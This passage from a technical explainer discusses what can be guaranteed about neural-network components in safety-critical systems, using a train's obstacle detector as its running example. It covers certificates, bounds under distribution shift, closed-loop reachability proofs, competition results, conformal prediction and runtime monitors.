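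Certificates can cover the whole operating environment when a model has only a few inputs. Suppose the braking network receives only the train's speed, up to 80 km/h, and the distance to an obstacle, up to 1,000 metres. Steps of 0.5 km/h and 1 metre divide all possible situations into 160,000 boxes. Suppose also that physics requires braking throughout one of these boxes. If the network brakes at the centre of the box, and a certificate guarantees the same output across the rest of it, the network is right everywhere in that box. Where the right answer changes partway through a box, engineers can require braking in the whole box. Images have far too many input values for this method.

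Certificates also work against an attacker whose options are limited. For example, a network might detect overheated wheel bearings from 20 temperature sensors, and an attacker might be able to take over any one of them. The perturbation set lets one sensor report any temperature in its range while the other 19 stay fixed. Under attack, the network can then miss an overheated bearing only if it would have missed it anyway or if the reading has no certificate. If the network misses 5 in 10,000 overheated bearings without an attack and lacks a certificate for another 4, the attacker can raise the miss rate to at most 9 in 10,000.

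## What can be guaranteed when the environment changes?

A robustness certificate covers changes to single inputs, but the whole operating environment can also change, for example when winter comes, the railway opens a new line, or people start leaving electric scooters on the tracks. To extend a guarantee to the new environment, engineers have to limit how large a change the guarantee covers or collect data after the change.

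### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift means that the data a model receives in use come from a different distribution than the data it was tested on. The shift can affect the inputs, the class proportions, or the relation between inputs and correct answers.

- Covariate shift: some inputs become more common, but the right answer for each input stays the same. Suppose the detector misses 2% of obstacles in snow and none in other weather. If 5% of the test obstacles were in snow, its measured miss rate is 0.1%. In a winter when 20% of obstacles are in snow, the rate is 0.4%.
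- Label shift: the proportions of the classes change, but each class looks the same as before. Suppose the detector misses 1% of animals and nothing else, and animals made up 10% of the test obstacles. On a rural line where they make up 40%, the miss rate rises from 0.1% to 0.4%.
- A changed relation: the same input now has a different right answer. If the railway decides that trains must stop for foxes, which they used to ignore, "no obstacle" becomes a miss on images where it used to be correct.

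A test-set bound no longer applies under any of the three because its 95% confidence holds only for random draws from the tested distribution. A larger test measures the old miss rate more precisely but provides no information about the new one.

### Three bounds for a detector that misses 0.1%

Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of obstacles in the tested environment. The total variation distance between the old and new environments is the most probability that any set of cases can gain, and the missed obstacles are one such set. Therefore

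new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + total variation distance.

At a distance of 0.01, the miss rate can reach 1.1%. This happens if 1% of the obstacles in the new environment are of a kind that the detector always misses, and they replace obstacles that it used to find. If the distance covers only the inputs, the bound needs another term for changes in the right answers. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), a set of university slides, gives a bound with both terms. If new rules changed the right answer for 0.5% of the old inputs, the limit on the detector's error rate would rise by another 0.5 percentage points.

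The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how unevenly the frequencies change. Let w be the probability of a case in the new environment divided by its probability in the old one. Then χ² is the average of (w − 1)² over the old environment. Let m be 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and let p be the old miss rate. The rise in the miss rate equals the average of (w − 1)(m − p). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares, so

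new miss rate ≤ p + √[χ² × p(1 − p)].

With χ² = 0.1 and p = 0.001, the square root is 0.01, so the limit is again 1.1%. The miss rate reaches this limit if the missed obstacles become eleven times as common and everything else becomes slightly rarer. But χ² is infinite if the new environment contains anything that could not occur in the old one.

Counting alone gives an upper bound on the miss rate of any subgroup. The detector misses 100 of 100,000 obstacles. A group that makes up 5% of cases contains 5,000 obstacles, so even if all 100 misses are in that group, its miss rate is 2%. In general, a group's miss rate is at most the overall miss rate divided by the group's share of cases. The 2% limit applies to every group that makes up at least 5% of cases, including groups nobody has thought of. It still holds if the train moves to a line where only one such group occurs.

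| Limit on the change | Highest new rate if the old rate is 0.1% | Highest new rate if the old rate is 0.01% | Old rate needed to stay within 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.01 | 1.1% | 1.01% | None is low enough |
| Chi-squared divergence of 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.33% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Any group with at least 5% of cases | 2% | 0.2% | 1 in 20,000 |

A better detector helps with the last two but hardly with the first, because the changed environment can contain entirely new obstacles even when the total variation distance is small. To show that a detector misses at most 1 in 20,000 obstacles, testers need to run it on about 60,000 obstacles without a miss.

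The subgroup bound is pessimistic because the worst group can consist of exactly the obstacles that the detector misses. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, consider only groups defined by attributes that the engineers choose, which for a train might be weather and time of day. Their method estimates the model's performance for each combination of attributes, then finds the worst group of a given size. The result is less pessimistic, but it doesn't protect against changes in other attributes.

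### Reweighting the old tests

Engineers who know both the old and new distributions can estimate the new miss rate by weighting each old test by w, as in Wiesbrock's correction for cats and dogs and in importance sampling.

Large weights make the estimate unreliable. The effective sample size shows roughly how many tests from the new environment would give equally precise results:

effective size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² ÷ (w₁² + … + wₙ²) ≈ n ÷ (1 + χ²).

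Suppose 100 of 10,000 test obstacles were in snow, and the train moves to a line where half of them are. Each snowy obstacle gets a weight of 50, and each of the others about 0.5. The effective sample size falls by 96%, from 10,000 to 396. A single miss in snow adds 0.5 percentage points to the estimated miss rate, five times the allowance. Even if the detector misses nothing, 100 successes in snow show only that its miss rate there is below 3%, so the overall rate could still be 1.5%.

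Reweighting also assumes that the right answer for each input hasn't changed and that every new condition appeared in the old tests. For camera images, nobody knows the probability of each input, so engineers have to weight by recorded conditions such as the weather and assume that snowy images on the new line resemble those on the old one.

### Certificates for a ball of distributions

Often nobody knows the new distribution, but engineers can bound the error for every distribution within some distance of the tested one. This set of distributions is called a ball, and the approach is called distributional robustness.

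Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, measure the change with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Their method treats the model as a black box and needs only its test results. For a model with error rate p and a ball of radius ρ, let s = ρ²(2 − ρ²). The error rate anywhere in the ball is then at most

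p + 2(1 − ρ²)√[s × p(1 − p)] + s(1 − 2p),

provided that ρ isn't too large. For a miss rate of 0.1% and a radius of 0.1, the three terms are 0.1%, 0.88% and 1.99%, so the limit is about 3.0%. A rise in the share of snowy obstacles from 5% to 13% is a change of about this size. If the detector misses 2% of obstacles in snow and no others, its actual miss rate after that change is only 0.26%. The limit is much higher because the same ball also contains a distribution in which 2% of the obstacles are of an entirely new kind.

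Weber and colleagues calculated such certificates, at 99% confidence, for EfficientNet-B7, a large ImageNet classifier, and for language models. They also generated 100,000 random changes in class proportions for one dataset of small photographs and one of reviews. The measured errors stayed within the certified limits, usually by a clear margin, which is expected because random changes rarely produce the worst case.

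Distances that compare how often each input occurs can be large even when a change is harmless. If a new camera makes every image slightly darker, so that no old image can occur again, the total variation and Hellinger distances both reach their maximum of 1. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change to the inputs that turns one distribution into the other, so it stays small when every image changes only slightly.

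Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, give a certificate for Wasserstein balls. It bounds the average loss, a score that is high when the model does badly:

1. Choose a price γ for changing an image. The cost of a change is usually its squared size.
2. For each image, find the change that makes the loss minus γ times the cost as large as possible.
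3. Average these maximum values and add γρ, where ρ is the radius of the ball.

No matter how the new environment alters an image, the loss can't exceed the maximum from step 2 plus γ times the cost of the alteration. These costs average at most ρ within the ball, so the average loss is at most the average maximum plus γρ, apart from sampling error.

Step 2 is easy only if the loss changes smoothly with the input and the penalty for changing the input is high, so the certificate covers only modest shifts. Step 2 is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so Sinha and colleagues used smoother activation functions. On handwritten digits, their network was at least 99% accurate, and the condition that makes step 2 easy held for 98% of the training images. But they left the sampling error out of the certificate they plotted, and they warn that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical use.

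In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) avoid the smoothness requirement by randomising the input, much as randomised smoothing does. One of their experiments concerns colour shifts, which multiply all the red, green or blue values in an image by some factor. They randomly change each image's colours before a standard network classifies it. If the random changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, measured in doublings of intensity, an average shift of 0.05 (about 3.5% in one channel) can lower accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

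A different randomisation, which picks one colour channel at random, does better. Kumar and colleagues certify an accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 for colour shifts of any size. The certificate holds with 99.9% confidence and took about 25 seconds to compute from 100,000 samples. This randomisation probably does better because multiplying a whole channel by a constant makes no difference once the program has rescaled the channel's brightness. The certificate covers only colour shifts, and Kumar and colleagues leave harder changes such as weather to future work.

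*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a verifier to prove that a network's loss can rise by at most L per unit of change to the input. A shift of average size ρ then raises the average loss by at most L × ρ. This guarantee still assumes covariate shift and that the average size of the shift is no larger than ρ.

### Who sets the size of the ball?

The mathematics works for a range of radii, so a manufacturer who is free to choose the radius can make a weak detector look good by using a tiny ball. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) observes that many methods rely on heuristic or even arbitrary choices.

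*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) splits the radius into two parts. One covers the sampling error in the test data, and engineers can calculate it. The other covers the change in the environment, and the paper assumes a value for it. More data from the old environment can reduce only the sampling error.

Researchers have proposed three sources of evidence for the size of the actual change:

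- Records and expert judgement. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) asks, for each input quantity, within what interval it will probably stay. This suits a model with 20 temperature sensors better than one with six million pixel values.
- Artificial shifts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation* arranges the training examples of each group along a line by similarity and holds out the 20% at either end in turn. It then chooses the radius that gives the best accuracy for minority groups on the held-out examples.
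- Past performance. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tries several radii and checks on how many batches of data each certificate would have held. A railway could do the same with images from past winters.

All three assume that the next change will resemble one that somebody has already seen or imagined. Measuring the change directly is also difficult. Weber and colleagues describe estimating the Hellinger distance from data as largely an open problem. A railway can compare weather records from two years, but that distance can only understate the full difference between the scenes, because it leaves out everything the records don't cover.

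It may be more useful to report the largest change that the detector can tolerate. A detector with a miss rate of 0.05% stays within 0.1% for every total variation distance up to 0.0005. The railway then has to judge whether obstacles that the detector can't see at all will stay rarer than 1 in 2,000, which its engineers can discuss without knowing any statistics. If the railway or the regulator does set a radius, it should do so before the manufacturer calculates the certificate.

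### Why unlabelled data aren't enough

A camera on a new line soon collects thousands of images, but people have to label them. Engineers may therefore have labelled data from the old environment and only unlabelled data from the new one. Researchers call learning in this situation domain adaptation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three assumptions that might make it work:

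- Similar inputs: any two classifiers of the chosen type disagree about equally often in both environments.
- A good shared classifier: some classifier of the chosen type has a low error rate in both environments.
- Covariate shift: the same input has the same right answer in both.

Performance in a new environment can be guaranteed if its inputs are similar to those in the old one and some single classifier performs well in both. If only one of these conditions holds, also assuming covariate shift is not enough for a guarantee, whatever the algorithm and however much data it gets.

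The proof uses a simple case in which the inputs are whole numbers and each classifier gives one answer below some threshold and the other above it. All the old inputs are odd, with the right answer 0, and all the new ones are even. No number occurs in both environments, so covariate shift holds automatically. With enough numbers, thresholds hardly distinguish odd numbers from even ones, so the old and new inputs count as similar. But the right answer could be 1 for all the even numbers or 0 for all of them, and the algorithm receives the same data either way. Its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

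Camera images resemble the odd and even numbers, since a camera almost never records exactly the same image twice. We can therefore learn little about new images by assuming that identical images have identical answers. The total variation bound is consistent with this, because the odd and even numbers are at the maximum distance of 1. Total variation distance includes every difference between two distributions, but estimating it can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Ben-David and colleagues' measure needs far fewer samples because it ignores differences that the classifiers can't detect.

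Training on reweighted data doesn't solve the problem either. In another of their examples, the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the new environment contains only those above 0.9. Ordinary training gives the answer 0 for all of these, while training on reweighted data gives 1. The available data are the same whether the right answer in the new environment is 1 or 0, but reweighting reduces the error from 100% to 0% in the first case and raises it from 0% to 100% in the second.

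Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives the standard bound in its current form:

new error ≤ old error + λ + discrepancy.

The discrepancy measures how much the model's disagreement with the other classifiers changes between the two environments, and engineers can estimate it from unlabelled data. λ is the lowest total of old and new error that any single classifier of the chosen type achieves. Estimating λ generally requires labels from the new environment. Stavropoulos proves that a different training objective removes the old error from the bound, apart from a small margin, but λ remains.

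Engineers therefore need a reason to believe that λ is small. People recognise a cow in snow as easily as in sunshine, so a good shared classifier exists, but the manufacturer's network may not be able to represent it. Tian's *Lecture 3* (2024) describes another solution, a formula that gives the right answers in both environments once engineers have estimated a few unknown numbers. For example, they can estimate braking force at low speeds and use it to calculate braking distance at high speeds, as long as the same physics applies, but no such formula defines what an obstacle looks like.

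Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under strong assumptions, the amount of data needed for adaptation can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of it can be unlabelled. The most reliable solution is to label a sample from the new environment. If the detector finds all of 2,995 independently sampled obstacles there, the railway regains its original guarantee without any assumption about the shift.

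### Algorithms that certify or decline

An algorithm may also refuse to give an answer. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives labelled training data and unlabelled data from the new environment. It either returns a classifier or rejects the new data. With high probability, it has to meet two conditions:

- Soundness: if it returns a classifier, the error rate in the new environment is at most ε.
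- Completeness: if the new inputs follow the same distribution as the training inputs, it returns a classifier.

Completeness rules out a learner that always rejects. Neither condition limits how the new inputs may differ from the old ones. The learner still needs some function of the chosen type to give the right answers in both environments. If no function does so perfectly, λ is above zero, and Klivans and colleagues prove that the guaranteed error must grow in proportion to λ.

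One of their methods suits classifiers with a flat boundary through the centre of the data. Suppose the inputs have two dimensions, and the training data fix the angle of the boundary to within half a degree either way. The classifier's answer is then uncertain only for inputs in the two thin wedges between the extreme angles, which contain 0.6% of the inputs if the data spread evenly in all directions. The learner measures the share of new inputs that fall into the wedges, and accepts if that share is still small but rejects if it is, say, 10%.

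A more general method compares moments, which are averages of products of inputs, such as the average of x₁ or of x₁ × x₂. The learner rejects if the moments of the new data differ from those of the training distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as its answer. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so if the moments match, its average is about the same in both environments. A polynomial that is close to a good one in training therefore stays close to it on the new data.

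The table lists some of the functions for which researchers have found algorithms or proved limits. Here, d is the number of inputs. The results for networks, which predict numbers instead of classes, come from *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025).

| Type of function | Assumed training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary through the centre | Single-peaked, such as a bell curve | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
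| Any flat boundary, no labelling errors | Bell curve | d to a power of order log(1/ε) |
| Any flat boundary, with labelling errors | Bell curve or random bits | d to a power of order 1/ε² |
| Decision tree of size s | Random bits | d to a power of order log(s/ε) |
| Network with one hidden layer of smooth (sigmoid) units | Bounded, with few extreme values | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Any convex region | Bell curve | At least exponential in d |

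For the railway's target of ε = 0.001, 1/ε² is a million, so the algorithm for flat boundaries with labelling errors would take far too long to run. Deeper networks are also impractical. For a general network with three layers of weights, ten units in the first hidden layer and an error of 0.1, the running-time bound of Chandrasekaran and colleagues contains a factor of about 2 to the power 1,265, ignoring constants and logarithms. Moment matching is also poorly suited to camera images, since six million pixel values have 18 trillion moments of degree two or less. And these algorithms train their own classifier, so they can't certify a detector that a manufacturer supplies.

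The early versions could also reject the new data after a tiny shift, as *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out. That paper provides versions that tolerate a moderate shift. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) first learns a rule for refusing individual inputs, then accepts or rejects the whole dataset based on how many new inputs the rule refuses.

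Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, if nothing limits the training distribution, an efficient algorithm for refusing single inputs yields one for rejecting a whole dataset, and vice versa. Both tasks are then believed to be intractable even for flat boundaries, so efficient algorithms need assumptions like those in the table. For flat boundaries, the paper also shows that an efficient algorithm needs no assumption about either distribution if it can obtain the right answers for inputs of its choice before it sees the new data.

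## Can a system with a learned part be guaranteed as a whole?

Most of the guarantees so far apply to one answer at a time, but the train's detector gives thousands of answers on every journey. If it fails on 1 image in 10,000 and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 images is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

Consecutive images look alike, so the detector's failures tend to cluster. Without any assumption about independence, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 images could be anywhere from 0.01%, if the detector fails on either all of them or none, to 10%, if it never fails on more than one.

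This clustering helps if a single false alarm stops the train, because fewer journeys contain one. But it makes collisions more likely, because the train hits an obstacle only if the detector misses it in every image. With a miss rate of 1 in 100 per image, the detector would miss an obstacle in all ten images once in 10²⁰ approaches if the misses were independent, but once in 100 if they always occurred together.

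A learned controller adds another difficulty because its outputs affect its next inputs. If a car steers slightly too far left, its next image comes from further left, where the controller may have had less training. Engineers call this a closed loop. A simulator search can find journeys that end in a crash, but to prove that there are none, engineers have to analyse the controller together with the vehicle.

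### Following every possible journey

Reachability analysis calculates, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. A state is the list of quantities that determine what happens next, such as a train's position and speed. For example, a small network might hold a train at its target speed by halving the difference x between the actual speed and the target every second.

1. Start with the set of all possible states, here every x from −1 to 1 km/h.
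2. Use a verifier to bound the network's output over the whole set. Here, the network changes the speed by between −0.5 and 0.5 km/h.
3. Use the equations of motion to calculate a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check that this set contains no unsafe state.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new set until the end of the period that the proof should cover.

If every set passes, the system is safe for the whole period from every starting state. If one fails, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated set may include states the system never reaches.

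### Why the bounds widen

In the example, the true difference halves every second. But a program that adds the range of x to the range of the network's output gets a new range of −1.5 to 1.5. It ignores that the network's output depends on x, so it allows for a train that is already 1 km/h too fast and speeds up by another 0.5 km/h. After ten steps, the calculated range reaches 58 km/h in each direction, while the true difference is at most 0.001 km/h.

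The shape of the set causes a second kind of error. Suppose the states form a square that turns 45 degrees at each step, and the program draws an upright box around it each time. Each box is 1.41 times as wide as the last. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the square.

A program has three main remedies: it can preserve the connections between steps by expressing later states as formulas in the starting state, split the set into smaller pieces, or use more flexible shapes than boxes. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines the first two in a program called CLIPPER, which can also split the set partway through a journey. With the same number of pieces, splitting partway through gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

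CLIPPER produced usable sets for ten of 12 problems from a 2025 competition, while CORA, the best earlier program, did so for eight. CLIPPER still reports its results as boxes. CORA uses more flexible shapes and was faster on problems with turning vehicles, probably because boxes fit rotating sets badly.

### Proofs without a chain of steps

A barrier function avoids the chain of growing sets. It assigns a number to every state, and engineers have to prove that this number is at most some limit in every starting state, is above that limit in every unsafe state, and never rises as the system moves. If all three hold, the system can't reach an unsafe state, however long it runs.

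For a train that can always brake at 1 m/s² or more, a suitable function is its braking distance minus its distance from the obstacle, v²/2 − d. At 20 m/s and 250 metres from the obstacle, the function's value is 200 − 250 = −50. While the train brakes at 1 m/s² or more, its braking distance shrinks at least as fast as the remaining distance, so the value never rises and the train stops at least 50 metres short. The proof requires checking one property of each state, without simulating whole journeys.

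A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path. For the speed controller, x² works because it drops to a quarter of its value every second.

The hard part is finding such functions. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that if engineers fail to find a barrier function, they learn nothing about whether the system is safe. They also describe a looser version in which the function's value may rise by a limited amount for a few steps, as long as it is no higher after any k steps than it was before them.

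Researchers increasingly train a neural network to serve as the function. Training checks the conditions only at sample points, so a verifier has to check all the states in between, as *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains. Many verifiers have trouble close to the target, where the function is almost flat. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) deals with this for a network that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet. A solver proves the conditions away from the target, and a classical calculation covers the small region around it. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that can't output a negative number, so there are fewer conditions to prove. It leaves systems with more state variables to future work.

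*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the amount of computation these checks need. Its method puts linear bounds on the network's slope as well as its output, and can verify larger networks than earlier solvers could. A control barrier function shows that in every state, some permitted action keeps the system safe. It doesn't show that a learned controller chooses that action, so engineers need a filter that overrides the controller when it doesn't.

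All these proofs also depend on the equations of motion. In one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, verifiers prove that a small drone returns to its target, but the proof replaces the real equations with a network trained to imitate the drone's motion. The proof covers the real drone only if someone also bounds the difference between the network and the real equations.

### What the 2026 competition verified

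ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for programs that analyse closed loops. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report the results for learned controllers in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Four programs (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks, the same as in 2025. The controllers had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, and most of the proofs cover 1 to 20 seconds of motion.

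The table shows how long each program took to prove a selection of the requirements. A dash means that it reported no proof.

| Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead slows | 3 s | 3 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal (ordinary training) | 412 s | 135 s | – | – |
| The same robot task (robust training) | 2 s | 22 s | 33 s | 8 s |
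| Drone reaches a set altitude within 5 seconds | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | – |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit for 40 seconds while docking | – | – | – | – |

The two robot controllers do the same job, but CORA took about 180 times as long on the one trained in the ordinary way. A manufacturer that wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training begins.

The docking controller is fairly simple, and simulations suggest that it meets its requirement. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of proving this to the requirement itself, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach could complete the proof only after the range of starting speeds was halved. In another benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a cart and updates 50 times a second. CORA succeeded only after the range of each of the four starting quantities was cut to 40% of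 its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

Some controllers were faulty. Three programs found flights in which the aeroplane controller breaks its requirement. JuliaReach's example starts with every quantity at its highest permitted value, and the controller breaks the requirement within 0.7 seconds.

The pendulum benchmark shows that a guarantee can depend on timing. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the controller meets its requirement if it updates every 0.05 seconds while the pendulum swings continuously. immrax, which models the controller as reacting at every instant, found a violation. *Closing the Loop* lists the same requirement as false when the pendulum moves in separate steps. Each result concerns a slightly different system, so they don't contradict one another. A railway would need a proof that uses the real update rate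 and delays.

### A camera in the loop

The competition's controllers receive quantities such as speed and distance directly. If a controller receives pixels, engineers have to replace the camera with an image generator.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this for a small aircraft that taxis along a runway, in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. A network reads images from a camera on the wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points. A simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle. The proof has four stages:

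1. They recorded 10,000 images in a flight simulator and reduced each to 8 × 16 grey pixels.
2. They trained a generator to produce such an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two extra numbers. The extra numbers account for other differences, such as which part of a dashed line is in view.
3. They joined the generator to the controller's network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128.
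4. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next.

The analysis proves that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if it starts at a reasonably small angle. If the starting angle is at most 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) later analysed several steps of the same system as one large network, which preserves the connections between the steps. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) also covers the motion between steps.

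The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 200 metres of one runway and left other weather and times of day to future work. They also restricted the two extra numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator often produced faulty images near the ends of the original range. To check the generator's coverage, they measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image it can produce. These distances show how well the generator covers the simulator's images, but not how well it covers images from a real camera.

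*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* points out that a replacement for the camera only has to lead the controller to the same actions, not match the camera pixel by pixel. That match has to be checked again whenever the manufacturer retrains the controller. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) calculates how each pixel can change as objects in the scene move, instead of using a learned generator. This requires a geometric description of the scene. A railway could write one more easily for a signal or a platform than for a fallen tree.

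The largest complete result so far is for the emergency braking task that Akinwande and colleagues used, in which a car must stop before reaching a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With grey images of 32 × 32 pixels and an existing generator, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. Most of these crashes were unavoidable, because even at the benchmark's strongest braking, about 7.9 m/s², no driver could stop in time from about 32% of the starting situations.

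The full analysis took 1,043 hours on a large graphics processor, for images with almost 6,000 times fewer values than the train's. More accurate networks can also be harder to verify. In about ten hours on the colour version, the program proved 120 cells safe with a small convolutional network, but only 10 with a larger network that uses attention. The larger network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

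### Adding a safety margin with conformal prediction

Proofs are not feasible for a full-sized neural network that processes camera images, but a system can still allow for the network's errors. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, turns any model's output into a range or set of answers that contains the correct one at a guaranteed rate.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle, and overestimates are dangerous. Engineers choose a success rate of 99% and proceed as follows:

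1. They collect 999 calibration cases that played no part in training and measure the true distance in each.
2. They give each case a score, which is the amount by which the network overestimated the distance.
3. They sort the scores and take the 990th smallest, say 12 metres.
4. In service, they subtract 12 metres from every estimate.

The true distance is then at least as large as the corrected estimate with a probability of at least 99%, provided the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. This holds because the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the 990th smallest calibration score only if it takes one of the last ten.

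This works for a network of any size or quality, but a bad one needs a large margin. The only assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. Any i.i.d. sample satisfies this assumption.

The 99% is an average over both calibration sets and inputs, like the error rate of the proxy for randomised smoothing. Nine times out of ten, a calibration set of 999 cases gives a true error rate between about 0.5% and 1.6%. If 3% of obstacles are in fog, the corrected distance could be safe for only 70% of those and 99.9% of the rest, and still be safe for 99% overall. Engineers can calibrate separately for fog if they have at least 99 foggy cases. But no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual camera image without further assumptions, because the same image almost never occurs twice.

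The guarantee also applies to one estimate at a time, so the errors can add up over an approach. Engineers can avoid this by scoring each approach by its largest overestimate. With 999 recorded approaches, a correction equal to the 990th smallest score then covers every estimate in 99% of new approaches. But the system runs in a closed loop, so if the 12-metre correction makes the train brake earlier, the camera records different images from those in the calibration runs. The engineers therefore need to check the final margin on fresh approaches that use it.

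For a detector that answers "obstacle" or "no obstacle", conformal prediction returns every answer whose score is acceptable. If it returns both, the system can decline to answer and slow the train. As with the proxy's approvals, the guarantee limits errors as a share of all images. If the system returns both answers for 80% of images and a single wrong answer for 1%, then 5% of its single answers are wrong.

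Verifiers can also use conformal prediction. NNV, an entrant in the contest that Kaulen and colleagues describe, has a mode that applies it to networks too large for NNV's exact methods. This mode gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Controlling other kinds of loss

An answer can be partly right. If an image shows five people and the detector finds four, engineers may want to limit the average share of people it misses. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends conformal prediction to any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as a setting becomes more cautious. For the detector, that setting could be the score above which it reports a person.

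With n calibration cases and a limit of α on the average loss, engineers choose the least cautious setting for which

(n × average calibration loss + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. With 999 images and a limit of 1%, the detector may miss an average of at most 0.9% of the people in the calibration images. With a limit of 0.1%, it must not miss anyone in them. The guarantee is again an average and requires exchangeable cases. A cautious enough setting can meet almost any limit, but a detector that reports a person in every image would constantly stop the train, so the railway also has to measure false alarms.

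### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Exchangeability fails when conditions change, so engineers add a runtime monitor that checks whether the system is still operating in the conditions they tested. A monitor can check the image, the activity inside the network, or recorded conditions such as speed and visibility. Checking recorded conditions is simple but can't reveal a strange object on a clear day.

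To detect unfamiliar images, a monitor calculates a score that is high when an image differs from the training data. Conformal prediction can set the alarm threshold. If the monitor raises an alarm only above the 990th smallest of 999 scores from familiar images, at most 1% of familiar images cause false alarms on average. At ten images a second, that could still mean a false alarm every ten seconds. To reduce this to about one a day, the monitor must raise an alarm on only about 1 familiar image in 860,000, and setting the threshold this way requires at least that many familiar images.

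The threshold limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar images the monitor will catch. In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn, from familiar examples alone, to catch every possible kind of unfamiliar input. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, the task can be impossible however much data the program gets. For example, if a grey tarpaulin looks exactly like gravel to the camera, a monitor can't flag one without flagging the other. Learning becomes possible under restrictions, such as when the number of possible inputs is finite, familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, and the program can represent every rule. There is little reason to assume that all of these conditions hold for camera images.

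*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, by Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), proves a related limit on checks made before use. Suppose two networks receive the same inputs, and one input is always zero during testing. The first network ignores that input and the second gives it a large weight. Their test outputs are identical, so they have the same accuracy and the same conformal guarantee. If the input becomes nonzero in service, only the second network fails. No test of outputs on the original data can distinguish the two networks, but an engineer with access to the weights can.

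A runtime monitor doesn't have this limit, because it checks the new inputs and can raise an alarm when the input that was always zero changes. Shakhovska and colleagues also tested a monitor that works without labels. Errors fell by 28% when the system used the monitor to decide when not to answer. That is useful, but a railway that relied on such a monitor would still face nearly three quarters of the errors.

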